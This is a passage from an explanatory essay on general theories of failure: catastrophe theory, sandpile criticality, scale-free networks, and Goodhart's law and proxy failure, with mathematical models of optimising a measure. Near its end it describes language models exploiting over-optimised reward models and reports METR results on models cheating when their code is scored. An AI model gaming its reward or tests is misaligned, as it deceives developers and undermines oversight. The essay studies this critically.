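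A "model" in this sense can be as simple as a device that does the same thing in every state, because all the states can share one response. A "good" regulator only has to make the outcome predictable, so a heater that always burns the house down qualifies. The theorem also assumes that the regulator fully knows the system's state, which animals and robots hardly ever do.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), by Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci, repairs part of this. Their version applies more widely, covering every good regulator, including needlessly complicated ones and ones with limited senses. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as it senses more. But they allow these beliefs to be trivial, to account for regulators that seem to have no model at all, so the theorem doesn't show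 that any particular regulator contains a detailed picture of the world.

People still cite the slogan as if it did. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rightly rejects an argument for machine consciousness based on the theorem, but "grants entirely" that regulation requires internal models, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) is more careful and judges the theorem's premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". Someone who wants to know whether a neural network contains a model of its surroundings has to examine the network.

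Engineers have a stronger result of this kind, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the 1970s. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) discusses it alongside the good regulator theorem. To cancel a whole class of disturbances perfectly, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates them. Suppose a car's cruise control adds 100 newtons of force for every km/h that the car is too slow. On a hill that requires 300 extra newtons, the car settles at 3 km/h below the set speed, because without a shortfall there would be no extra force. If the controller instead keeps adding force for as long as any shortfall remains, it can settle only when the shortfall is zero. The total force it has added then stays constant, like the pull of the hill, and in that modest sense that total is a model of the hill. Engineers use this method, called integral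 control, in factories, aircraft and central heating.

### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom published a general theory of sudden change in 1972. His theorem concerns systems that always settle where some smooth quantity, the *potential*, is at a minimum, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. If at most four factors control such a system, its sudden jumps typically take one of seven forms, called the "elementary catastrophes". Much like the argument about water and magnets, the theorem gives a reason to ignore details, and mathematicians accept it.

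The most popular of the seven is the *cusp*, which has two control factors, a and b. The system's state x satisfies

x³ − bx − a = 0.

When b is positive, some values of a allow two stable values of x. When b is negative, x changes smoothly with a. For b = 3, there are two stable values when a is between −2 and 2. If a rises slowly from −3, x stays low until a reaches 2, then jumps from −1 to 2. If a then falls again, x stays high until a reaches −2, then drops from 1 to −2. The upward and downward jumps happen at different values of a, an effect called *hysteresis*.

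In his popular 1976 article *Catastrophe Theory*, Zeeman presented the theory as a possible language for the "inexact" sciences. His main example is a dog that is both angry and afraid. An angry dog that becomes more frightened keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly flees, while a frightened dog that becomes angrier cowers and then suddenly attacks. Zeeman applied the same diagram to fish defending their nests, to human arguments and to the relief of self-pity. For arguments, he derived the advice that people should state their case and leave so that the other side can calm down. He also built a device from a cardboard disc and two rubber bands, in which the disc jumps when someone moves the end of one band far enough.

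Physicists can calculate the disc's potential, which is the energy stored in the rubber, but nobody had shown that a smooth potential exists for the dog or that only two factors control it. Zeeman inferred the cusp from the fact that such dogs either attack or flee, then used the cusp to explain that same fact. Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, took a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman as typical and concluded that many such models are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist".

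Zeeman's diagram does imply two predictions about fish that a diver could check by measuring distances. A fish returning to its nest should turn to fight at a shorter distance from the nest than the one at which it gives up chasing an intruder, and a larger intruder should be able to come closer before the fish attacks. But even if both predictions held, they would support any theory in which fish tend to carry on with what they are doing, not the cusp in particular.

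The most damaging case was a model of the 1972 disturbances at Gartree Prison in England. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) describes how Zeeman measured "alienation" by adding punishments to segregations, and "tension" by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. He fitted a cusp to the scattered points. Critics called the variables arbitrary and the statistics improper, and Rosser, who defends catastrophe theory, thinks they were mostly right. Thom conceded in 1983 that the main criticism, that the models were inadequate in practice, was essentially well founded, but he had wanted the theory to classify analogous situations, not to predict. In his critical study *Catastrophe Theory*, which has the same title as Zeeman's article, Sussmann left out nearly all of Thom's own applications because of what he admitted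 was a "Popperian" bias.

Other criticisms now look weaker. In 1974 Zeeman modelled stock market crashes with two kinds of trader, those who buy shares priced below their worth and those who buy because the price is rising. In his model, a higher proportion of trend-followers makes sudden crashes possible. Zahler and Sussmann called this unscientific because the trend-followers would not have rational expectations. On 19 October 1987, the American market fell by 22%. Rosser reports that models with both kinds of trader have since become common in financial economics, though few use catastrophe theory.

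Rosser thinks scholars rejected a good theory along with its bad applications. Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, blames many of the negative reactions on simplistic applications that were unsuited to statistical testing. Both defences seem fair, but they also narrow the theory's scope. Economic models rarely have a potential, time can't serve as a control factor, and the seven forms are only some of the ways systems can jump. The theory works well where a minimum principle holds. *Chaos and Complexity Seminar*, the announcement of a mathematics talk, gives the example of light caustics, such as the bright curves that sunlight makes at the bottom of a cup.

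### Sandpiles

Water reaches its critical point only if someone sets the temperature and pressure precisely. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems reach a critical state without such tuning, which they called *self-organized criticality*. Their main example is a simulated sandpile on a square grid. Each square has a number that stands for the local slope. The computer adds 1 to a randomly chosen square. If a square's number goes above 3, it loses 4 and each of its four neighbours gains 1, which may push some of them above 3 and continue the avalanche. Units that cross the edge of the grid disappear. The computer adds nothing more until the avalanche ends.

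While its slopes are low, the pile has small avalanches and gets steeper, until avalanches become large enough to reach the edge and flatten it. The pile therefore settles into a state with avalanches of all sizes, where small ones are common, large ones are rare, and no size is typical. Applied to disasters, this is a single-cause theory of failure. A great earthquake or a mass extinction would need no special trigger, because the same small push could start an event of any size. Bak and Maya Paczuski wrote in 1995 that no "quick-fix" could stabilise such a system.

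Experimenters soon tried real piles. *On Self-Organized Criticality and Synchronization in Lattice Models of Coupled Dynamical Systems* describes two main designs: slowly turning a drum partly filled with grains, and dropping single grains onto a cone-shaped pile and recording what fell off the edge. Manna reports in *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality* that only some experiments found evidence of criticality. According to *Breakdown of self-organized criticality*, small piles usually behaved almost critically, while large avalanches dominated in bigger ones.

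One reason is inertia. A moving grain keeps moving and knocks others loose, whereas in the simulation only the local slope matters. *Patterns and Collective Behavior in Granular Media* adds that real sand has two critical angles, one at which it starts to slide and a lower one at which it stops. A large avalanche therefore leaves the pile well below the angle at which the next can start, so the pile does not stay at a single critical point. Creutz reports in *Self-organized criticality*, however, that piles of long-grain rice showed criticality, while short-grain rice gave more ambiguous results. Long grains roll less, so inertia probably matters less.

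The shape of the grains mattered in these results, which is a problem for a theory whose appeal is that details don't matter. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) points out another detail that matters. The simulated pile stops being critical if there is even a small chance of losing sand somewhere inside it.

Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, give the most careful defence. They separate four claims that people have made under the same name:

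- Some systems in nature tune themselves to a critical point.
- Self-organized criticality causes all *fractals* in nature, meaning shapes that look alike at every scale.
- It causes all power laws.
- It explains why history depends so much on small accidents.

They defend the first, call the second and third wrong, and regard the fourth as much more speculative. They answer that "sandpile" was only a memory aid and that the original papers also discussed coupled pendulums, which is a reasonable reply to the experiments with sand. But they concede that, apart from computer simulations, there is still no unambiguous evidence for any of the four claims. Even the original simulation disappointed them, because physicists have never fully determined how its avalanches scale. Later models, such as one based on the rice piles, match the theory much more closely.

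### Scale-free networks

In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert studied how many links each node has, called its *degree*, in three networks. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, quotes their finding that the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents". Researchers call such networks *scale-free*. Barabási and Albert proposed one process that produces them, *preferential attachment*, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

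The power law follows if one node joins at each step and makes m links, each to an existing node chosen with probability proportional to its degree. After t steps the degrees add up to about 2mt, so a node with k links gains about m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) links per step. A node that joined at step s then has about m√(t/s) links at step t. It has more than k links only if it joined before step t × m²/k², so the share of nodes with more than k links is m²/k². If every newcomer makes two links, about 1% of nodes have more than 20 links and 0.01% have more than 200.

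Many later papers described most real networks as scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested this claim on 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. Some data sets contain several degree distributions, such as one for incoming and one for outgoing links. For each distribution, they fitted a power law to the upper tail (the nodes with the most links), checked whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with four alternatives. They then sorted the data sets into overlapping categories.

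| Category | Main requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | As "strong", for at least 90% of the distributions | 4% |
| Strong | As "weak", with an exponent between 2 and 3 and no better alternative | 10% |
| Weak | As "weakest", with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% |
| Weakest | A power law is plausible for at least half of the distributions | 29% |
| Super-weak | No alternative is clearly better for at least half of them | 46% |
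| Not scale-free | Neither "weakest" nor "super-weak" | 49% |

The results varied by field. No social network reached the two strongest categories, while 28% of technological networks counted as strong. Excluding the fungal and slime-mould networks, which made up 28% of the sample and all failed, raises the share in the strongest category only from 4% to 5%. The share is 18% if a single suitable distribution is enough to qualify a whole data set.

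The replies mostly dispute the definition. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) points out that a sample from a scale-free network is not strictly scale-free itself, so researchers who see only part of a network should expect deviations. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that standard tests can wrongly reject a power law when the degrees of neighbouring nodes are correlated. It uses a method from the physics of critical points to examine how the distribution changes with network size, and finds that many networks have an underlying scale-free structure. It also cites Voitalov and colleagues, who allowed deviations among nodes with few links and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare. Holme thinks that changing some of the terminology would settle much of the dispute.

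The defenders are right that a test can be too strict, since in a network with a million nodes it can detect a deviation far too small to matter. But Broido and Clauset had already ignored nodes with few links when they fitted the tail. They also made a more telling comparison, which doesn't require a perfect fit, between a power law and a *log-normal* distribution. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which happens when many independent factors multiply together. The log-normal fitted better in 48% of data sets and the power law in 12%, with the rest inconclusive.

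### Why a power law is weak evidence for a process

Even a perfect power law would be weak evidence about its cause. Suppose many firms start with one employee each, and every year each firm that is still growing has an even chance of doubling in size or stopping for good. Half the firms reach at least 2 employees, a quarter reach at least 4, and an eighth reach at least 8, so the share that reaches size s is 1/s. This is a power law, although the firms never influence each other, nothing is at a critical point, and no firm benefits from already being large. If the chance of stopping is three in four instead, the share is 1/s², which has the same exponent as preferential attachment.

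Broido and Clauset mention other processes that can produce scale-free networks, including one in which genes are copied with errors and one in which designers optimise a system against expected damage. Watkins and colleagues list power laws with no obvious connection to self-organized criticality, such as the sizes of moon craters and of fragments of frozen potatoes. Some simulated piles have avalanches that follow a power law even though events in different places are uncorrelated. If several processes each make a power law probable, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is close to 1.

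Investigators can do better by observing the process itself. For preferential attachment, they can check whether nodes gain links in proportion to the links they already have. Broido and Clauset accept that strong evidence of this exists for citations between scientific papers. For self-organized criticality, investigators can look for correlations across space and time, which Bak and his colleagues originally meant to explain. Watkins and colleagues complain that researchers first used event sizes as a stand-in for these correlations because sizes were easier to measure, and later forgot the difference.

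Which process is at work matters for preventing failures. Suppose a country's power cuts follow a power law. If the grid resembles a sandpile, engineers who prevent small cuts may let stress build up and make large ones more likely. If each cut spreads like one of the coin-tossing firms, stopping cuts early will prevent large ones too. The sizes of past cuts fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, engineers could compare regions that put more effort into preventing small cuts with regions that put in less.

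### Tools that survived

Defenders of these programmes can point to much useful work besides integral control and the growth equation. Ecologists have used models with two stable states since the 1970s. In a well-known model of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips conifers in North America, birds keep the caterpillars rare while the forest is young. As the trees grow, they support more caterpillars than the birds can eat, the stable state with few caterpillars disappears, and the population explodes. Rosser also describes a 1986 model of Great Lakes trout, used to study how many fish people could catch without causing a collapse. He takes it as proof that catastrophe theory has practical uses.

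The claims about power laws also led researchers to develop better ways of fitting distributions and comparing them with alternatives. Broido and Clauset suggest using their collection of networks to test other sweeping claims, such as that most social networks are highly clustered. They also note that scale-free networks remain useful for some calculations, such as how infectious a disease must be to spread, even when the real network only has a heavy tail. Bak gave physicists who study solar flares and the aurora the idea of measuring how often bursts of each size occur. Watkins and colleagues argue that such observations can remain valuable even if scientists heavily modify or abandon the theory that prompted them.

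*There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) makes a stronger case for very simple models. In its example, a minimal model of the change from smooth to turbulent flow in certain fluids gives quantitatively accurate results because it belongs to the same universality class as the real transition. Anyone making this argument about a new system has to show that the model and the system share a universality class. The ecologists did something similar but more modest when they derived the budworm's two stable states from how fast the caterpillars breed and how many of them birds eat, both of which they could measure in the forest.

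## Goodhart's law and the demand for a specific mechanism

The budworm model is convincing because it identifies the parts of the forest that matter and shows how changing any of them would change the outcome. Goodhart's law, as most people quote it, does neither. It doesn't explain how a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target, how fast this happens, or whether anyone is worse off as a result. Some researchers have responded by looking for one mechanism behind every case, while others have worked out the conditions under which optimizing for a measure does harm.

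### Mechanisms and interventions

In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as entities that engage in activities, such as pushing or attracting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) adds that, in most accounts, the parts are organised and work together to produce some effect. The mechanism of a nerve signal, for example, includes the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. A clinical trial can show that a drug helps patients recover without revealing any of the steps by which it works.

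James Woodward proposes a simpler test, in which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C, as in a randomised experiment. A man who takes birth control pills won't get pregnant, but he wouldn't get pregnant without them either, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

Causal claims also hold only over some range. Hooke's law is that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. A spring that pulls with 10 newtons when stretched 5 centimetres pulls with 20 at 10 centimetres, but at 50 centimetres it may snap. A useful causal claim therefore includes what would change if we changed the cause, and roughly where that stops being true.

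Woodward holds that an explanation isn't deeper just because it applies to more kinds of things. A law that joins a gas law to a law of falling bodies covers more cases than either one, but it adds nothing about what the pressure of a gas depends on. Newton's law of gravitation is deeper than Galileo's law of falling bodies because we can also use it to work out how a body would fall if the earth were heavier or the body started much higher up. Some philosophers disagree and count wider scope as a merit in itself. If Woodward is right, finding Goodhart's law in peacocks improves our explanation of exam coaching only if we learn something more from peacocks about what exam coaching depends on.

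### Proxy failure

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to find one mechanism. It begins in Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials feared the plague and paid for every dead rat. Deliveries soared, but the rat population seemed unaffected. As the corpses piled up, the officials switched to paying one cent per tail and opened the scheme to everyone. Soon people noticed tailless rats running around the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents had started farming rats. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats because they were now worthless.

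John and colleagues call this *proxy failure* and find it in dozens of other cases. In each, they identify a *regulator* that has a *goal* and rewards or selects *agents* according to a *proxy*, something it can observe that stands in for the goal. None of the four has to involve a conscious being.

| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat bounty | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Residents | Rat tails |
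| School tests | Government and funders | Knowledge and skills | Teachers and schools | Test scores |
| Addiction | The brain system that ranks behaviours | The person's wellbeing | Neural representations of actions | Dopamine signals |
| Peacocks | Peahens | Healthy offspring | Peacocks | Tail plumage |
| AI | The AI system's architecture | Success by ethical means | Possible strategies | Objective function |

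Their theory consists of three propositions:

- A system with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it.
- Rewarding or selecting on the proxy creates a pressure that pushes proxy and goal apart.
- The proxy diverges from the goal when nothing in the system counterbalances or constrains this pressure.

They support the first by pointing out that regulators can rarely observe a goal directly, cannot foresee everything agents might do, and have to rank their options on a single scale. Officials could not count all the rats in Hanoi every week, and a count would not have told them whom to pay.

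The second proposition has something closer to a mechanism. Some actions promote only the goal, some only the proxy, and some both. In a school, lessons on subjects outside the exam might promote only the goal, drills in guessing the examiners' favourite answers only the proxy, and reading lessons both. The government rewards test scores because it wants more reading lessons. But drills are often the easiest way to raise scores, so teachers do more of them and may drop the subjects outside the exam. This account passes Woodward's test because we can use it to work out what to change. If the examiners varied the questions so much that drilling stopped working, rewarding scores should do less harm, and an inspector could check this by counting the hours spent on each kind of lesson.

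The account is less successful as a single mechanism for all five cases. John and colleagues write that "the physical mechanisms vary from case to case" and that the recurring pattern is structural. Addictive drugs act on dopamine signalling, while the rat farmers responded to money. By Machamer, Darden and Craver's standard, these are different mechanisms that correspond in structure. John and colleagues also admit that existing formal models are specific to particular fields, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like.

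### Whether the third proposition could be false

Suppose a hospital rewards short stays. Under the third proposition, if patients start going home too early, nothing held the pressure back, and if they don't, something did. If we learn about the opposing forces only from the outcome, no outcome can count against the proposition, as with the "capable guardian" of routine activity theory. John and colleagues come close to this reasoning when they suggest that the continued existence of an apparent proxy failure may indicate "slack in countervailing pressures".

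They could avoid the circle, because they also name constraints that we can look for beforehand. One is competition. A firm whose internal targets drift too far from making money may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to fix them. Other constraints are proxies that nobody can fake and employees who care about the goal itself. In an apocryphal story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced millions of flimsy ones, and when the reward switched to weight, it made a single enormous nail. Competition couldn't correct the factory, because its customers couldn't buy nails elsewhere.

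A health ministry could test the third proposition at twenty hospitals that reward short stays by having outside doctors review a random sample of discharges at ten of them. If reviews are a constraint, early discharges should increase more at the other ten. If early discharges don't increase at any of the hospitals, even where nobody can find a constraint, that is evidence against the proposition. A supporter could always suggest a hidden constraint afterwards, such as the nurses' professional pride, but would then need to measure it before the next trial.

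Economists have derived a more specific prediction from a related model, in which an employer chooses how strongly to reward a measure that employees can distort. Lincoln Electric, for example, once paid typists for each keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. In the model, the worse the measure tracks what the employer wants, the less strongly the employer should reward it. This may explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. The prediction would fail if we found that firms reward measured output just as strongly in jobs where it is a poor guide to performance.

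The word "divergence" makes the third proposition easier to satisfy than it looks. John and colleagues explain that a proxy fails when it moves away from the goal, even if the failure is only partial. A test that tracks learning a little less closely than it used to has therefore "failed", even if pupils are learning more than ever.

### Three commentaries

The journal published the article with 20 commentaries by 35 authors from at least six fields. Many offered further examples, but three challenged the theory's central terms.

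Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, asks whose goals determine whether a system has failed. We say that an addict's behaviour has gone wrong because we judge it by the whole person's long-term plans, even though the dopamine system is working as it should. Pernu proposes a more general account in which one adaptive system tries to control another, which changes in response. That would cover the rat farmers well. But Pernu also thinks it reasonable to assume that this happens in all real, natural processes, which makes the account even harder to refute than the one it is meant to improve.

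The biologist Peter Nonacs argues that two of the ecological examples are not failures. Evolution favours peahens with many grandchildren, and a healthy son with a dull tail may never find a mate. A son with a magnificent tail will, so the father's tail is an accurate guide to how many grandchildren a peahen is likely to have. His huge, cumbersome tail would make him a poor choice only if her goal were healthy chicks.

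The other example is marsupials that give birth to more young than they have teats. In one observed litter of opossums, 18 newborns raced for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that the young put too much of their growth into strong forearms, which help them win the race at the expense of their general health. Nonacs replies that a newborn gains nothing by winning a teat and then dying before it can breed, so natural selection should favor the balance between forearm strength and health that is also best for the mother.

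Nonacs gives a better example, the bright colours of poisonous animals. Harmless species often copy them, so the colours can be a very inaccurate sign of danger. But predators rarely stop heeding them, because attacking a poisonous animal is far worse for a predator than missing a meal. Whether a proxy stays in use despite cheating therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does and who suffers it, which the third proposition leaves out.

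Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers, who study how people understand one another, describe failures that don't involve a proxy in the theory's sense. A landlord asks a tenant to do some weeding, and the tenant pulls out three weeds and stops. A parent tells a child to put the tablet down, and the child puts it on the table and keeps watching. Both goals were easy to express, and the tenant and the child understood them but deliberately exploited the wording.

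Ullman and Bridgers show that this difference affects which remedy works. A list of exceptions gives a determined child more wording to exploit, whereas "you know what I mean" may work because it appeals to what the child and the speaker already understand. The phrase has no effect on a program that only maximises a score. If an intervention works in one case but not the other, then by Woodward's test the two cases depend on different things, even though both look like an agent gaming a request.

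### Failure relative to a goal

John and colleagues reply that proxy failure is always relative to a particular choice of regulator, goal and agent, and that many disputes over examples arise because people choose these differently. This answers Nonacs quite well, since a peacock's tail can be a bad guide to a son's health but a good guide to the number of grandchildren. Being relative doesn't in itself make a notion suspect, because whether a key fits also depends on the lock.

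But the reply makes the theory looser, because people who study a case can choose the goal after they know what happened. John and colleagues discuss the artificial sweetener aspartame, which activates the receptors for sweetness without supplying the energy that sweetness normally indicates. The proxy has failed relative to the receptors' evolutionary purpose but succeeded relative to a dieter's wishes, and the article classes the case as "proxy appropriation", in which a lower-level failure serves a higher-level goal. If the same facts can count as failure, success or appropriation, another example adds little support to the theory.

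Jonathan Bartlett, another commentator, asks for rules that would stop investigators from assigning purposes ad hoc. The simplest rule would be to name the regulator, goal, agent and proxy, and a way to measure the goal, before looking at the outcome. That is easy in Hanoi, where the officials stated their goal in advance. It is much harder for peahens, because biologists have to infer their goals from evolutionary theory and the birds' behavior. So the theory is sounder for schools, firms and government offices than for animals, and trying to cover both has probably made it less specific.

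### Four ways for a measure to go wrong

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant took the opposite approach and split Goodhart's law into at least four variants, which John and colleagues summarise. The hospital that rewards short stays could suffer from any of them.

| Variant | What happens | Example in the hospital | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores owe something to luck | The ward with last month's shortest stays mostly had easy cases | Average over more months |
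| Extremal | The link between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values | After heart surgery, leaving on day 6 rather than day 9 is a good sign, but leaving on day 1 is not | Stop rewarding stays below a set length |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure directly, which does not change the goal | Managers move discharge dates forward, but patients recover no faster | Act on what makes patients recover |
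| Adversarial | Agents respond to the reward by manipulating the measure | A ward discharges patients on paper and readmits them under a new record | Audit the records |

John and colleagues argue that all four fit their general mechanism. They treat the last two as functionally equivalent because in both, something raises the measure without serving the goal, whether it is a person with plans or a blind process. For the first two, they point out that a wrong inference does damage only once someone acts on it.

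That may be the right classification, but the variants still need different repairs. An audit would catch the ward with the false readmissions but do nothing about the ward that was merely lucky. A hospital board that knows only that "the proxy failed" can't tell which repair it needs.

### A measure as goal plus error

The regressional and extremal variants are simple enough for mathematics. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

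M = G + ξ,

where G is the true value of an option, ξ is the error, and M is the score we see. The options could be job applicants, research papers or versions of a neural network. Optimising means keeping only options whose score M is above some threshold and then raising the threshold.

Suppose G and ξ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If an applicant scores 4, G and ξ add up to 4, and because they have the same distribution, each is expected to contribute half. The applicant's expected true value is therefore 2. An applicant who scores 2 has an expected true value of 1. On average, the score overstates the true value by 1 point at a score of 2 and by 2 points at a score of 4, but the employer still does better by choosing the applicant who scored 4.

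The slogan is partly right here. Across all applicants, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71. Among those who score above 4 (roughly one in 430), it is only about 0.27, so the test is a much worse guide to who is best within that group. Yet the group's average true value is 2.2, far above the overall average of 0. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the *benign* form. It counts as divergence, and so as proxy failure in the broad sense, even though optimising the measure was the right thing to do.

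### Heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common than very large true values. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, as in the power laws for avalanches and networks.

Suppose a company tests 10,000 applicants whose ability runs from 0 to 9, with 1,000 people at each level. Nobody cheats, and 99% of the scores match the applicants' ability exactly. A software fault adds a random amount between 1,000 and 1,000,000 to the scores of the other 100 people, ten at each level. If the company hires everybody who scores at least 9, it gets 1,090 people with an average ability of 8.6. If it hires only the top 100, it gets exactly the people with faulty scores, whose average ability is 4.5, the same as the expected average if it had hired at random.

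El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a *strong* one, where it does harm. They get the weak form when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is heavier than a normal distribution's but lighter than a power law's. If the average error is 0.1, the expected true value rises with the threshold until it reaches about 0.90, then stays there. They get the strong form when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, so that among the top scorers, a higher score indicates a lower true value.

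The correlation between measure and goal is a poor guide to when this will happen. When errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, which is high by the standards of social science, selecting less than about the top half may be unsafe. With 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed instead, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative down to roughly the best one in 50 billion.

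This specific version of Goodhart's law identifies what the outcome depends on (the tails of G and ξ), what would happen if those tails changed, and over what range of selection the measure remains useful. It also might not apply to a given test. An employer could check by putting a random sample of the top scorers through a long trial period and seeing how their true ability varies with their score.

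With fixed distributions, the model covers luck and extreme values but not rat farming, which began only because the officials offered a reward. Including such responses requires specifying how the reward changes the error. For example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that recommendation algorithms on social networks change the behaviour of their users, and that this feedback might itself produce heavy tails. They show the effect in a very simplified simulation of one user, which is not yet evidence about real platforms.

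### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is unrelated to the true value, which is often false. For example, weak applicants may have more reason to exaggerate than strong ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in two cases.

When goal and error are both normal, dependence changes the numbers but not the general picture. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ, and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to be high together. For high scores, the expected true value is roughly the score times

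(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With equal variances, the expected true value is always half the score. If a is 4 and b is 1, a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 3.2 when c is 0, 2.9 when c is 1, and 4 when c is −1. A negative covariance raises the expected true value here because the error tends to lower the score when the true value is high. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the measure is positively correlated with the goal. Under that assumption, optimising the measure keeps advancing the goal.

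Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case combines a heavy-tailed error with a light-tailed goal, and the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest, as when the least competent job applicants tell the biggest lies. Optimisation then drives the goal towards its minimum. In one version, the average true value is 1 without any selection, but about 1/400 among options that score above 20, and at high scores each doubling of the threshold cuts it to a quarter. They also found that the goal falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so heavier tails are not always worse when error and goal depend on each other.

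They constructed this example to show that such harm is possible, and it is not evidence of how common the harm is. They note that we observe neither the goal nor the error in practice, and call for studies to find which real tasks have heavy tails.

### What a proxy leaves out

A measure without random error can still go wrong if it covers only part of what we want. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If resources are limited and a proxy counts only some of the features that matter, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. Otherwise, we could cut an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to increase the features the proxy counts.

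In Neth's example, we value happiness x and beauty y equally, so the true value is x + y, but we measure only happiness. Resources limit us to states where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither x nor y is below 0. Maximising happiness leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. Whether this optimisation does harm or some good depends on where we started, since the total falls from 6 if we had 3 of each but rises from 4 if we had 2 of each. With full information, we could have reached about 6.6.

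Neth uses such cases to criticise Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm, and proposes another. Full optimisation will leave us worse off than we are now if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every achievable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the current one. This is a better candidate for a law than the third proposition of the proxy failure theory, because we can try to judge whether the condition holds before anyone optimises anything. For example, it holds if we start with 3 of each but not if we start with 2.

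The theorem concerns only what happens eventually, and Neth is clear that it doesn't establish how soon the harm arrives. Some people argue that a misspecified goal in a powerful AI system would end in human extinction, but that much stronger claim needs other premises. Neth recommends that we stop optimising when things start to get worse, then look for a better proxy. To do this, we have to notice whether the true value is rising or falling, though we don't have to measure it exactly, and an AI system has to let us switch it off.

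### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models face this problem in practice. Asking people to rate millions of answers would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a *reward model*, a program that predicts the ratings people would give, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and training can push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

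Neth points to Gao and colleagues (2023), who observed this pattern in experiments where a large reward model stood in for human judges. They trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, then optimised a language model's answers against one of them. At first both ratings improved. With more optimisation, the smaller model's rating kept rising while the large model's rating levelled off and fell.

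They could even fit a curve to it. When they generated many answers and kept the one the smaller model rated highest, the large model's rating followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The rating peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the formula implies that the whole gain has gone. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, it peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to 0 when d is 10. Larger reward models did better, so the experiment also showed one thing a developer could change.

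These results are the closest Goodhart's law has come to Hooke's law, because they include a quantity to adjust, a predicted response and a point where the benefit ends. Their main weakness is that the "true" rating came from another reward model, so the curve shows how one model's ratings diverge from another's. Human judges might have disagreed with both. The values of α and β were also fitted to particular models and methods, and developers can't assume they hold for their own.

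METR's 2025 results are more recent, but they concern scoring code rather than reward models, and we can't infer from a rate of cheating where further training stops helping. The newest models' lower rates on complex tasks don't locate that point either, since developers could have achieved them with a better reward, less training against a bad one, or closer monitoring. To find it for a current model, a developer would have to keep the reward fixed, save copies of the model at several stages of training, and have people grade a random sample of each copy's answers without seeing the reward scores.

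## Falsifiability and novel prediction

The formula for over-optimised reward models could easily have been wrong, for example if the large model's rating had kept rising. Loose theories of failure don't rule out any result this specific. Philosophers have argued for about a century over how much this matters.

### Popper's complaint about Adler and Freud

In the lecture *Science* (Popper, 1962), the philosopher Karl Popper recalls working in Vienna in 1919 with Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit the theory. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case, Adler's experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

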